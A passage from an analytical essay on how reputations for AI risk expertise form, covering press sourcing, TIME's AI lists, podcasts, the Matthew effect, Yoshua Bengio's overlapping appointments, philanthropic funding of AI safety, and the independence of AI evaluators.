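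Reporters can quote industry heavily and still be critical of it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of coverage from 2020 to 2023 in The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo. The study found the coverage more critical than earlier researchers had assumed. But even a sceptical article can make its subject better known, and a reporter who later needs a source may remember the name but not that the article was sceptical.

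### "Expert" and "godfather"

Reporters also choose how to describe their sources. Barakat found that "AI experts" in the New York Times articles often meant people from technology companies, while one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". She thinks "outside" implies that the real experts are inside the industry. It could also be a compliment, since an expert outside a company has less reason to flatter it. Her other example is more convincing. One article reported warnings from "civil society groups and academics" without naming any of them, so readers could not check what they knew.

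The label "godfather of AI" is even less informative about risk. In January 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reported in Fortune that Bengio's new research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". In May, Fortune published *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), also about Bengio. Both may be true of him, since someone can become much more hopeful and still be very worried. But the label gave both headlines the same authority, although Bengio earned it for his work on neural networks, which isn't evidence for either claim.

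People who reject the warnings use the label too. Nicole Janssen, who co-founded a Canadian AI company, told The Logic that students come to Canada because Hinton and Bengio are "the godfathers of AI", but complained that much of what they say about AI is very negative. Janssen has a commercial interest in a more cheerful message, but she distinguishes admiring the two men's research from accepting their view of the danger, a distinction often missing from headlines.

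### TIME's list of influential people

Since 2023 the magazine TIME has published an annual list of the 100 most influential people in AI. In *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, its editor-in-chief, Jacobs (2023), wrote that editors and reporters spent months asking dozens of sources for recommendations, then cut hundreds of nominations to 100. Jacobs called the group "in many ways a map of the relationships and power centers" behind AI. According to Climate Change AI (2025), whose co-founder was on the 2025 list, the staff also consulted industry leaders that year.

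TIME has long distinguished being influential from being right. Its Person of the Year for 2025 was "the Architects of AI", and DW (2025) pointed out that earlier choices included Hitler and Stalin. TIME's first AI list included both Dario Amodei, who had signed the statement on extinction, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that anyone can estimate that risk, according to Princeton University's *TIME magazine’s TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023). The 2025 list included Pope Leo, according to MIT RAISE (2025).

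TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) credits a lead editor and 17 reporters by name, and divides the honourees into leaders, innovators, shapers and thinkers. It classes the actor Ben Affleck as an innovator. The list includes Paris Hilton but not Jensen Huang, an omission that Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME's 2026 list* (2026) criticises. Huang was on the 2025 list, and his omission a year later presumably does not reflect a loss of knowledge about AI.

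Such turnover is common. A Chinese technology reporter, writing in 凤凰网's *吴泳铭、李飞飞登《时代》百大AI人物封面，华为何庭波共11位华人上榜* (2026), counted 11 people of Chinese descent on the 2026 list, nine of them for the first time, and explained that TIME wanted people who represented the year's most important trends. The introduction to *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI* (Jacobs, 2026) promises "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders". Because the list favours new names, a missing name does not suggest that someone found the person incompetent, as it might on a professional register.

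The entry for Max Tegmark shows how the magazine treats people who warn of catastrophe. Tegmark, a physicist, founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. TIME's *Max Tegmark* (2026) describes the institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, a second letter in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence, and his meetings with politicians from both parties. It also mentions the institute's safety grades for AI companies, the highest of which that summer was Anthropic's C+. These are good reasons to call him influential, but the entry does not examine whether his view of the danger is correct, which TIME's criterion does not require.

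Other entries have moved further from research. The 2024 list from TIME included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys. The critics of AI companies on the 2026 list included Senator Bernie Sanders and Liz Shuler, the president of America's main union federation. The State of AI (2026), an online commentary, contrasts them with the critics of three years earlier, who were mostly researchers voicing concerns publicly. Politicians and union leaders may well have more influence over AI than researchers do, but their power comes from votes or union members, so a place on the 2026 list does not by itself show expertise.

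TIME also has commercial ties to the industry. Jacobs disclosed in 2023 that the magazine's owners, Marc and Lynne Benioff, had invested in AI start-ups, as had Salesforce, which Marc Benioff runs. The State of AI reports that the consultancy Deloitte was the main sponsor of the 2026 list, and that its consulting chief was due to speak at a TIME dinner alongside some of the honourees. The commentary found no sign that sponsors affect who gets chosen, but it raises the concern that the list helps TIME fill events with prominent people, which gives the magazine a reason to choose people whom sponsors would like to meet.

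### How a list entry becomes a credential

Honourees and their employers quickly present a place on the list as a qualification. According to The State of AI, the robotics company AgiBot and the photo agency Shutterstock had both issued announcements about their own people by lunchtime on the day TIME published the 2026 list. Universities do the same. *UVA Darden’s Anton Korinek Named to TIME’s List of Most Influential People* (Perez, 2025) is a business school's announcement about one of its economists. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, keeps *TIME100 Most Influential People in AI* (CAIS, 2023) in its online newsroom.

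The entry then appears in biographies. The World Economic Forum's *Yejin Choi* mentions the computer scientist's two places on the TIME list in the same sentence as her MacArthur fellowship, just before ten best or outstanding paper awards from AI conferences. The paper awards are much better evidence of her ability as a researcher, because the people who gave them had to judge research. Compilers of later lists also use earlier ones. *Haute 100 AI Leaders*, from the lifestyle magazine Haute Living, mentions Sam Altman's places on TIME's lists in its entry for him.

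A place on the list can even lead to a place in a survey of experts, as it did for the 12 honourees who joined the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. News reports of the panel's estimate of catastrophic risk will attribute it to experts. Without anyone having to misdescribe them, some of those experts qualified because journalists had considered them influential.

### Podcasts

A podcast host often chooses guests alone and answers mainly to the audience. On 10 April 2025, the commentator Douglas Murray challenged Joe Rogan's choices on The Joe Rogan Experience, one of the world's most popular podcasts. As Jon Kåre Time recounts, Murray asked Rogan why he so often invited "people who have appointed themselves experts who are not experts". The other guest, the comedian Dave Smith, called this objection anti-democratic. He argued that outsiders like him had been right about school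 closures and the origin of the COVID-19 pandemic when credentialed experts were wrong.

Smith has a point about credentials, since experts did make serious mistakes during the pandemic, as Murray later conceded. But a few outsiders being right would not show that Rogan is good at finding them, because listeners would also need to know how many of his other guests were wrong. Murray was also an odd person to defend expertise, since he made his name partly by attacking elite institutions. The Reuters Institute's *A new vocabulary for journalism’s growing problem with expertise*, which summarises Jon Kåre Time's project, warns journalists against feeling superior, because they also have to decide every day whose knowledge counts.

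One advantage podcasts have over newspapers is length. A 20-word quotation shows almost nothing about how a person reasons, but in three hours a guest can set out a whole argument and answer questions about it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman thinks laypeople can learn something from seeing which of two rivals deals better with objections. This only works if somebody raises good objections, which a host who has spent years talking to AI researchers may be able to do but a newcomer to the subject probably can't.

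Timothy Gowers, for example, had a recorded conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky that has not been released. If it had been, listeners could easily have concluded that Yudkowsky's case had survived a severe test, although Gowers thinks he probably raised only familiar objections.

Fact-checking is also harder in a long conversation. A newspaper editor can hold a story until a reporter confirms a doubtful claim, but a podcast guest can make dozens of claims in one sitting, and the host cannot stop to check each one. Later corrections will not reach everyone who heard the mistakes.

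A good performance can bring more invitations, because other hosts can hear that the guest speaks well. A British technology journalist interviewed for *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* said that broadcasters who find a plausible and fluent speaker tend to stick with that person for too long. Podcast hosts have the same reasons to do so. Hosts can also become authorities themselves. TIME's 2024 list included the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and its 2026 "thinkers" included the YouTuber Hank Green (Вильтовский, 2026, *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ*). An invitation is therefore weak evidence of expertise, and a guest's answer to a well-informed question is better evidence.

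### What newsrooms can do

Journalists have good reasons for returning to the same people. Finding a new source takes time, and the new source may say nothing usable. Jon Kåre Time describes a reporter working alone on a Sunday who must quickly write an article about new dietary guidelines and will most likely call someone familiar. Reporters at some tabloids and online outlets told the Reuters Institute researchers that they also had to meet traffic targets. Some admitted reusing quotations from other articles, a practice one described as close to stealing. A researcher may therefore appear in five newspapers when only one reporter chose to interview them.

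Some leading scholars do not want to talk to the press, and others explain their work badly. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann holds that experts are people who interpret knowledge for those who have to act on it. If he is right, explaining is part of an expert's job. Frequent quotation is fairly good evidence that someone can do this, though people can also explain a mistaken view clearly.

Reporters have to judge their sources, because they must decide whom to call and whom to put first. The philosopher Alfred Moore told Jon Kåre Time that journalists overstep if they try to pick the winner of a dispute between experts, but may spread harmful misinformation if they make no judgement at all. He concluded that "there are no shortcuts". Reporters need meta-expertise, the ability to judge who is qualified to speak on a subject without having mastered the subject themselves.

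Reporters can learn who the experts are partly by asking specialists about each other. The Reuters Institute project points out that much of what matters, such as whom a field takes seriously, never appears in print, and that reporters have unusual access to the people who know. It also warns that this approach can entrench an elite consensus. For AI risk, a reporter can reduce that danger by asking people from different fields. If a machine learning researcher claims that an AI system could defeat every human defence, a computer security specialist is a better person to ask about it than another machine learning researcher.

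Quoting both sides is also fairer on AI risk than in some other disputes. False balance means giving opposing claims equal weight when the evidence for one is much better, as when a programme sets a climate scientist against someone who denies that the planet is warming. Nobody has shown that the evidence about extinction by AI is so one-sided, so a reporter who quotes both Hinton and LeCun does not mislead readers about the state of the debate. Readers still need to know that many researchers hold views between theirs, which reporters may leave out because two confident opponents make a livelier article than someone who thinks the risk is anywhere from 1% to 20%.

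Newsrooms could also record whom they quote. One British outlet had begun tracking the gender of its sources because, as a journalist there put it, "you always end up going back to certain people". The same record could include each source's employer and how often the outlet had quoted them, so editors could see whether they were relying on the same few people.

The easiest improvement is to replace the word "expert" with a short description of what the person has done. "Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic" is a few words longer than "AI expert Jacob Coxon", but it lets readers judge which questions he is qualified to answer. A reporter can mention any financial stake he has in the same sentence.

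When a source recommends a policy, the reporter can ask how much of the recommendation depends on evidence. The philosopher and journalist Vanessa Schipani, whose work the Reuters Institute project uses, argues that the public can have good reason to trust scientific advice even without a consensus, provided that the scientists respond to evidence and that value judgments are made openly and with accountability to the public. A researcher who wants to slow AI development could say how likely they think catastrophe is and how low that probability would have to be for them to change their recommendation. Readers could accept the estimate and still disagree with the threshold.

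## Checking whether several recognitions are independent

The researchers whom reporters quote most often also tend to have prizes, panel seats and places on lists. Each of these may reflect a separate judgement of the person's work, or one committee may have judged the work and the others trusted that committee. A CV doesn't show which happened. A judgement that merely copies an earlier one adds no evidence, so if the later committees relied on the first, the whole list provides little more evidence of expertise than its first entry.

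### The Matthew effect

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton explained how recognition can grow in this way, drawing on his colleague Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little, mainly when the two write a paper together or make the same discovery separately. One physicist said that when he was unknown, it irritated him that famous people got the credit for things he had also worked out. By the time of the interview, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "For unto every one that hath shall be given".

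This can happen without any dishonesty. Scientists cannot read everything in their field, so they choose what to read partly by whether the author is well known. Merton cites research in which psychologists based 15% to 23% of their choices of articles on who had written them. He describes a self-fulfilling prophecy in which readers study a famous author's paper with special care, so they get more out of it and conclude that the author deserves the reputation.

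Merton did not think it was always harmful. Eminent scientists have usually done good work before, and their names help important findings spread quickly. The harm comes when people judge a paper by its author's name instead of reading it. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science once turned down a paper that had lost its author's name, taking it for the work of a crank. When the committee learned that the physicist Lord Rayleigh had written it, they decided it had merit. Merton admitted that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees behave like this.

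Honours also create differences between people of equal ability, because places are limited. The French Academy has 40 seats, and Descartes, Molière and Proust never held one. Whoever takes the last seat gains a title that an equally good rival lacks, and the next committee may take that title as evidence of greater ability.

Merton also described "cumulative advantage" in the distribution of money and posts. Successful research centres receive larger grants, which help them attract better students, who make the centres more successful. Recognition can therefore produce real competence. If a government appoints someone to chair an assessment of AI risk, that person will read drafts by dozens of specialists and will probably end up knowing more than a rival who started out equally well informed.

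### A model with two equally able people

A simple model shows how large a gap can grow between two equally good people. Suppose Anna and Ben each start with one press mention. Each new mention goes to one of them with a probability equal to that person's current share of mentions, as if every reporter picked an old article at random and called whoever it quoted. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn.

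The first new mention is equally likely to go to either of them. If Anna gets it, she has two mentions out of three, so she gets the next one with probability 2/3. The chance that she gets both is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. Ben has the same chance of getting both, which leaves a 1/3 chance that they get one each. If reporters had tossed a coin for each mention instead, Anna and Ben would have got one each half the time.

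The same pattern holds for any number of new mentions, n. Every sequence in which Anna gets k of them has the same probability, whatever the order:

probability of one such sequence = k! × (n − k)! ÷ (n + 1)!

The number of these sequences is n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!). Multiplying the two gives:

probability that Anna gets k of the n new mentions = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

Since k does not appear in this result, every split is equally likely. When 98 new mentions have brought the total to 100, Anna is as likely to have 99 as 50. In the long run her share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. It ends above 75% a quarter of the time and below 25% another quarter, so half the time one of the two has more than three-quarters of the mentions. If reporters chose by tossing a coin, the chance that either would have more than 75 of the first 100 mentions would be less than one in a million.

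Early luck also lasts, because each new mention changes the shares by less than the one before. If Anna had started with two mentions to Ben's one, perhaps because she happened to answer her phone, she would end up ahead three times out of four. Even when the two start level, one of them ends up with at least 90% of the mentions in a fifth of cases, though an observer who saw Anna with that share would probably conclude that she was the better researcher.

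The model unrealistically leaves out quality. If some reporters ignored the earlier coverage and judged Anna and Ben for themselves, the shares would eventually move towards those reporters' verdict, though very slowly if there were only a few of them. So a single conferrer who looks at the work can do some good even when most of the others copy.

### Songs, citations and grants

To measure how strong the effect is in practice, a test has to keep quality the same and change only the recognition. Comparing famous people with obscure ones doesn't do this. Merton reports that Nobel laureates scored 85 on a measure of how visible physicists were to their American colleagues, while physicists with no awards scored 17, but the laureates had presumably done better work too.

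Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), did this with pop music. They set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they wanted. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads measured how much people liked each song without outside influence. The others could also see how many earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so that the songs' popularity could develop separately in each.

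In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less popular than among people who chose alone. The inequality grew in a second experiment, which ranked the songs by downloads instead of scattering them across the screen. It also became harder to predict which songs would succeed, and a song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between.

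*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the songs' apparent popularity, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although the very best songs eventually recovered. If reputations for expertise work like this, a long list of recognitions is good evidence that someone is not hopeless, but poor evidence that they are better than a competent colleague with a short list.

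Scientists might be harder to influence than teenagers choosing songs. Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang tested this in *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), using appointments as an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, one of the most prestigious positions in American biomedicine. Because an honour does not improve the papers its recipient has already published, they compared citations to the new investigators' earlier papers with citations to closely matched papers by scientists who were not appointed. The investigators' earlier papers gained citations after the appointment, but the gain was small and brief.

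This is the most reassuring of the three results, because it suggests that specialists who can judge a paper for themselves pay little attention to its author's new title. However, the gain was larger when the paper's quality was uncertain and when the author had been less well known. Nobody can yet check an estimate of the likelihood of AI catastrophe, so its quality is very uncertain. Titles therefore probably influence how people receive such estimates more than how they receive biology papers.

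Recognition seems to increase a researcher's later funding much more than their later citations. In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt studied a Dutch grant programme for people who had recently finished their doctorates. They compared applicants who scored just above the funding threshold with those who scored just below it. Reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally, so which side of the threshold an applicant fell on was largely luck. Over the next eight years, those just above it accumulated more than twice as much research funding as those just below.

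*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, which summarises the Dutch study, attributes the gap to winners having more resources to spend on new applications and losers no longer competing. Bol and his co-authors found no evidence that what winners achieved with the first grant explained their later success. So quality explains very little of the later difference between people who were close to the line. It may explain most of the difference between the strongest and weakest applicants, whom this comparison leaves out.

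A British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026), found something similar. It followed 814 medical researchers who had reached the last stage of competitions for early-career awards, 408 of whom won. The data were weighted so that winners and losers matched in age, earlier publications, previous funding and other respects. Winners went on to receive more research income, but overall they did not publish more papers or receive more citations than losers. Successful women were cited more than unsuccessful women, but men showed no such difference. The analysis excluded 45 losers who had won a similar award elsewhere. This probably exaggerates the gap in income, but it makes the lack of a gap in publications more convincing, because the comparison left out some of the most successful losers.

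### Yoshua Bengio's appointments

Few people in the debate over AI risk hold as many official positions as Yoshua Bengio. *One Expert, Many Seats*, by the writer Peter Kahl (2026), examines how these positions overlap. Bengio has chaired the International AI Safety Report, and in March 2026 he became co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa. He sits on the European Union's panel, has advised the Canadian government since 2019 and chairs the group that advises Canada's AI Safety Institute. He also advises the Alignment Project, a British research programme that funds work he leads.

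Bengio's scientific standing is real. He won the Turing Award and, according to the United Nations, is the world's most cited computer scientist. Kahl calls him one of the most distinguished computer scientists alive, thinks governments have every reason to seek his advice and alleges no wrongdoing. Kahl directs his questions at the institutions that appointed Bengio.

One of them concerns a contract with Mila, the AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. In August 2024 the UK government gave Mila £200,000 without competition to work on the first International AI Safety Report, saying that no other organisation could supply the services. In April 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced in *International Resource* (2025) that it planned to give Mila another £720,000, again without competition, to employ writers, editors and designers for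 the next edition. DSIT awarded the contract the following month.

The first reason DSIT gave was "the unique relationship with Yoshua Bengio as chair of the Report". Ministers had appointed him directly and he selected the writers, so DSIT reasonably wanted the people working on the report to be accountable to him through his institute. DSIT also called Mila a global leader in AI safety research, but added that Bengio had tailored the institute to complement his research. The contract followed from his appointment as chair, so an outsider should not count it as a second judgement of his expertise or as an independent judgement of Mila's.

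DSIT recorded that it had prepared an assessment of conflicts of interest, as the law requires. According to Kahl, a member of the House of Lords later asked if ministers would release the document or a shortened version. A minister replied that the law required the government only to confirm that the assessment existed, which it had done. Outsiders therefore know that DSIT considered conflicts of interest, but not which ones.

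Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes as an international coalition offering up to £1 million for research on alignment. The government named Bengio to the project's expert advisory board in July 2025. By February 2026 the project had £27 million and was funding 60 pieces of research, including one that Bengio leads at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reports that the Canadian institute whose advisory group Bengio chairs also put money into the project.

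In October 2026 the government answered a question about this in the Lords. Kahl reports that LawZero was to receive up to £697,756 over 21 months for staff costs and overheads, and that the money goes to the organisation, not to Bengio personally. The government also said that the advisory board has no role in choosing which projects to fund. That is an important safeguard, but the government did not say what interests the board's members had declared or whether anyone had stepped aside from discussions, though the question had asked about both.

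Kahl notes that advisers kept out of grant decisions can still influence a programme's priorities beforehand. The programme published its first call for proposals on the day the government announced the board, so Bengio and his fellow advisers may have had no influence on that call unless someone consulted them earlier. The government was open about the overlap, announcing the grant and describing LawZero as Bengio's organisation.

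More generally, Kahl argues that each institution checks only its own decision. Procurement officials examine a contract and grant reviewers examine an application, and both can follow all their rules without anyone examining how the decisions fit together. He asks only that each institution consider an expert's other roles where they affect the job it is giving them, and he does not want a global supervisor of expert appointments. This seems modest and sensible.

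The overlap also makes agreement between two official reports weaker evidence than agreement between groups with no members in common. Bengio selected the writers of the International AI Safety Report and co-chaired the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026. Mila supplied staff for the first and says that several members of its community contributed to the second. Both reports had many other contributors, including the UN panel's 39 other members, so their agreement still reflects more than Bengio's opinion.

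### The dating test

Kahl himself raises the possibility of a Matthew effect, in which later conferrers relied on earlier ones instead of judging independently. He concludes that the public record does not settle whether this happened. When Britain announced that Bengio would chair the report, though, it presented his membership of a UN advisory board as one of his credentials, which suggests that the earlier appointment may have influenced the later one.

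Those who confer expert status can also gain prestige from these appointments. When Britain chose Yoshua Bengio as chair in November 2023, he was already co-chairing an AI advisory council for Canada's innovation minister. The minister then told The Logic that the choice was an example of Canada's leading role in governing AI. In February 2026, on the day the second report came out, a member of the House of Lords called its chair one of the "so-called godfathers of AI" and asked the government to convene another group of experts, according to Westminster Brief.

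An outsider can look for signs that a person's recognitions depend on one another by listing them by date, finding the reasons given for each, and asking what each conferrer could have examined that earlier ones had not. The table does this for seven decisions about Bengio and his organisations.

| Decision | Date | Grounds on record | Fresh evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 2019 | Breakthroughs in neural networks | Yes, his research |
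| Chair of the International AI Safety Report | November 2023 | The announcement cited a UN advisory board | Not clear |
| Renewal as chair | By April 2025 | DSIT noted the successful delivery of two earlier reports | Yes, his work as chair |
| Contract for Mila | May 2025 | Bengio's role as chair, Mila's expertise | Little |
| Grant for LawZero | By February 2026 | An application for funding | Yes, a research proposal |
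| Member, then co-chair, of the UN panel | February and March 2026 | The UN's biography cites the Turing Award, citations, Mila and LawZero | Not clear |
| Member of the EU panel | After the 2025 call | Published criteria, including scientific impact | Not clear |

Kahl's essay does not explain why Bengio was chosen for his Canadian roles or his seat on the Alignment Project's board, so these are also unclear cases.

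The test can mislead in both directions. Press officers often add honours to an announcement after the selectors have decided, so a mention of an earlier title does not prove that it influenced anyone. Selectors who never mention a prize may still have considered only people they had heard of. A journalist can ask the selectors how the person's name first came up and what they read before deciding. Officials can make their own judgement more independent by removing names from written work before assessors read it, as happened by accident to Lord Rayleigh's paper.

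Judging from the public record, three of the seven decisions probably rested on fresh evidence. ACM judged Bengio's research on neural networks, the British government had seen him run an international assessment, and the Alignment Project's reviewers had a proposal for AI safety research. Few people in this debate have been judged favourably on three such different kinds of evidence. An official who wants someone to chair an assessment could reasonably count all three decisions in his favour. But they don't help a journalist who wants to know whether Bengio's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is accurate, because none of the three bodies had any way to test it.

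## Checking whether funders created the experts

One donor's money can produce many experts, and some critics say this happened in AI safety. They argue that a few rich people paid for a class of experts who fear AI catastrophe, so outsiders can learn only what the donors believe from the experts' agreement. Others say much the same about experts who play down the danger, whom they say AI companies fund.

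The charge that funders created the experts combines four claims: that funders paid for the experts' posts, that they chose people for their conclusions, that the money gave those people influence they would otherwise have lacked, and that the experts would think differently without it. Grant records are enough to check the first claim. It is much harder to find out what an expert would believe today if they had spent the past ten years in a different job. Critics on both sides tend to prove the first claim and leave readers to infer the other three.

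### One foundation's grants

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest donor to AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that it has given away $7 billion so far. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts its giving in 2025 at more than $1 billion. That total includes global health, farm animal welfare and other causes. The foundation's public grant lists suggest that roughly $400 million of it went to AI safety.

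The table lists some of the grants that matter most to the dispute. Open Philanthropy published the early sums for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, published a later one. Granted AI, a website that lists grants, has a copy of Open Philanthropy's text about the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The other figures come from Smith and from Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

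| Recipient | Sum | Date | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for safety work | $30 million | 2017 | Politico |
| CSET, to launch it | $55 million over five years | Before its 2019 launch | Granted AI's copy of the grant text |
| CSET | $42 million | 2021 | Politico |
| Redwood Research, four grants | $9.42 million | 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
| Redwood Research | $10.7 million over 18 months | After 2021 | Open Philanthropy |
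| First group of policy fellows | Nearly $3 million | 2022 | Politico |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | Late 2022 | Politico |
| RAND, for AI and biosecurity | $15.5 million in two grants | April and May 2023 | Politico |
| Redwood Research, for work with outsiders | $1.1 million | 2025 call for proposals | Good Ventures |
| Redwood Research | $36 million | November 2025 | Smith |

These grants total about $208 million over nine years. Both a journalist's figure and the funder's text are available for only one of them, the grant to launch CSET, and the two match.

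The foundation does not deny that it created part of the field. After a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside organisation to analyse the breach. When Smith asked, Berger said that organisations like Redwood "clearly would not" exist without philanthropy. He added that regulators could later hire the people who gain experience there. Through *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving now invites founders to start more AI safety initiatives.

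### The fellows in Washington

Politico investigated the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy helped start in 2022. Horizon paid the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fellow in a fourth senator's office had come straight from OpenAI.

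Fortune (2023) summarised the report as showing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". That overstates the secrecy, because Open Philanthropy's website named the fellows and their hosts, which included Senator Martin Heinrich, the Senate Commerce Committee's space subcommittee and the Defense Department's policy office. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such posts. David Skaggs, who used to chair the board of Congress's ethics office, raised the better complaint that an intermediary like Horizon makes the original donor harder to identify. He compared the arrangement to a pro-Israel lobby paying for foreign policy staff through a friendly foundation.

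The two sides disagreed about how Horizon chose its fellows. Horizon and Open Philanthropy both said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who "share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". Open Philanthropy also said in the document that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's later web page left out the sentence about shared interests.

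Both accounts could be true, because a fellowship on catastrophic risks attracts mostly people who already worry about them, even if nobody asks applicants what they believe. Some fellows also worked on other subjects. The fellow at the Commerce Committee worked largely on a law on computer chips, and the one in Senator Todd Young's office mainly on biotechnology.

Supporters and critics agreed that Congress had far too few staff who understood technology, so a free and knowledgeable assistant was bound to have some influence there, though it is harder to tell how much. The senators' offices said that they made their own decisions and that senior aides supervised the fellows. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page that encourages donations, states that every fellow who finished the programme has stayed in policy or public service. But people who apply for a policy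 fellowship usually want such a career anyway, so this would suggest that the fellowship made a difference only if similar applicants whom Horizon rejected had gone into other work.

Some of the experts that donors funded were already established. RAND was a well-known think tank long before Open Philanthropy existed, and its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had overseen technology policy in the White House. In April 2023, the month of RAND's AI grant, its researcher Jeff Alstott sent allies a plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He testified to the Senate that September, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony he heard "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND replied that its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. Even if those rules work, a grant for work on AI risk determines what a respected institution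 studies, and therefore which dangers it tells senators about.

The critics quoted in Politico also thought the donors' allies would profit from licensing. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on its board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued that licences would protect large companies, because only they could afford to comply. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that the rules would burden large companies and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to give any returns from Anthropic to charity, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing because it looked like "picking winners". Moskovitz's promise and Clark's opposition make a plot to enrich Anthropic less likely, though they don't settle who would gain from licensing.

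There were other cases besides the fellows. A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported on several new, well-funded groups in the city, most of them linked to effective altruism.

### Evaluators who share donors and staff

AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators, whose authority depends on their independence. In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on how evaluators embedded in companies should work, which called for them to be "meaningfully independent". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, asked whether the forum's members are independent themselves.

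Bak-Coleman traced a repeated pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities help start evaluator organisations, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. His main example is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley has advised OpenAI on policy, held a fellowship at CSET, directed a programme at the donor-advising charity Longview Philanthropy and helped found the Forecasting Research Institute. Bak-Coleman notes exceptions among the members, and says he relied heavily on AI to chart the connections and would welcome corrections.

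He then asks readers to imagine oil companies in place of the AI companies, with a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paying for the inspectors. The comparison is fair about how the funding looks. METR itself asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. The comparison is weaker as evidence of bias, because an oil heir who paid people to warn about climate change would not obviously be serving the oil business.

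Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, makes a more specific criticism. He examined the forum's 19-page standard for independence and found that its question about jobs asks only whether an evaluator works for the company, or for a direct competitor, at the same time as evaluating it. The journal PNAS, by contrast, asks researchers to declare interests from the previous 48 months. He gives several examples:

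- One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, but METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a report that evaluated OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention his former job.
- OpenAI chose Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, although Anthropic, its rival, had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, the standard requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar the arrangement. American heart specialists use a stricter rule when writing guidelines, under which a panellist with a tie to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote.

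The job talks are the most serious of these, because readers had to rely on METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic had redacted. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures. The standard did not require METR to disclose them, so a less scrupulous evaluator could have met the standard without doing so.

None of his examples shows that an evaluator softened a finding. METR had publicly criticised the evidence in an Anthropic risk report that May. Banning former company staff would exclude many of the people who know how AI companies work. But if three evaluators share a donor and have hired from one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent evaluators.

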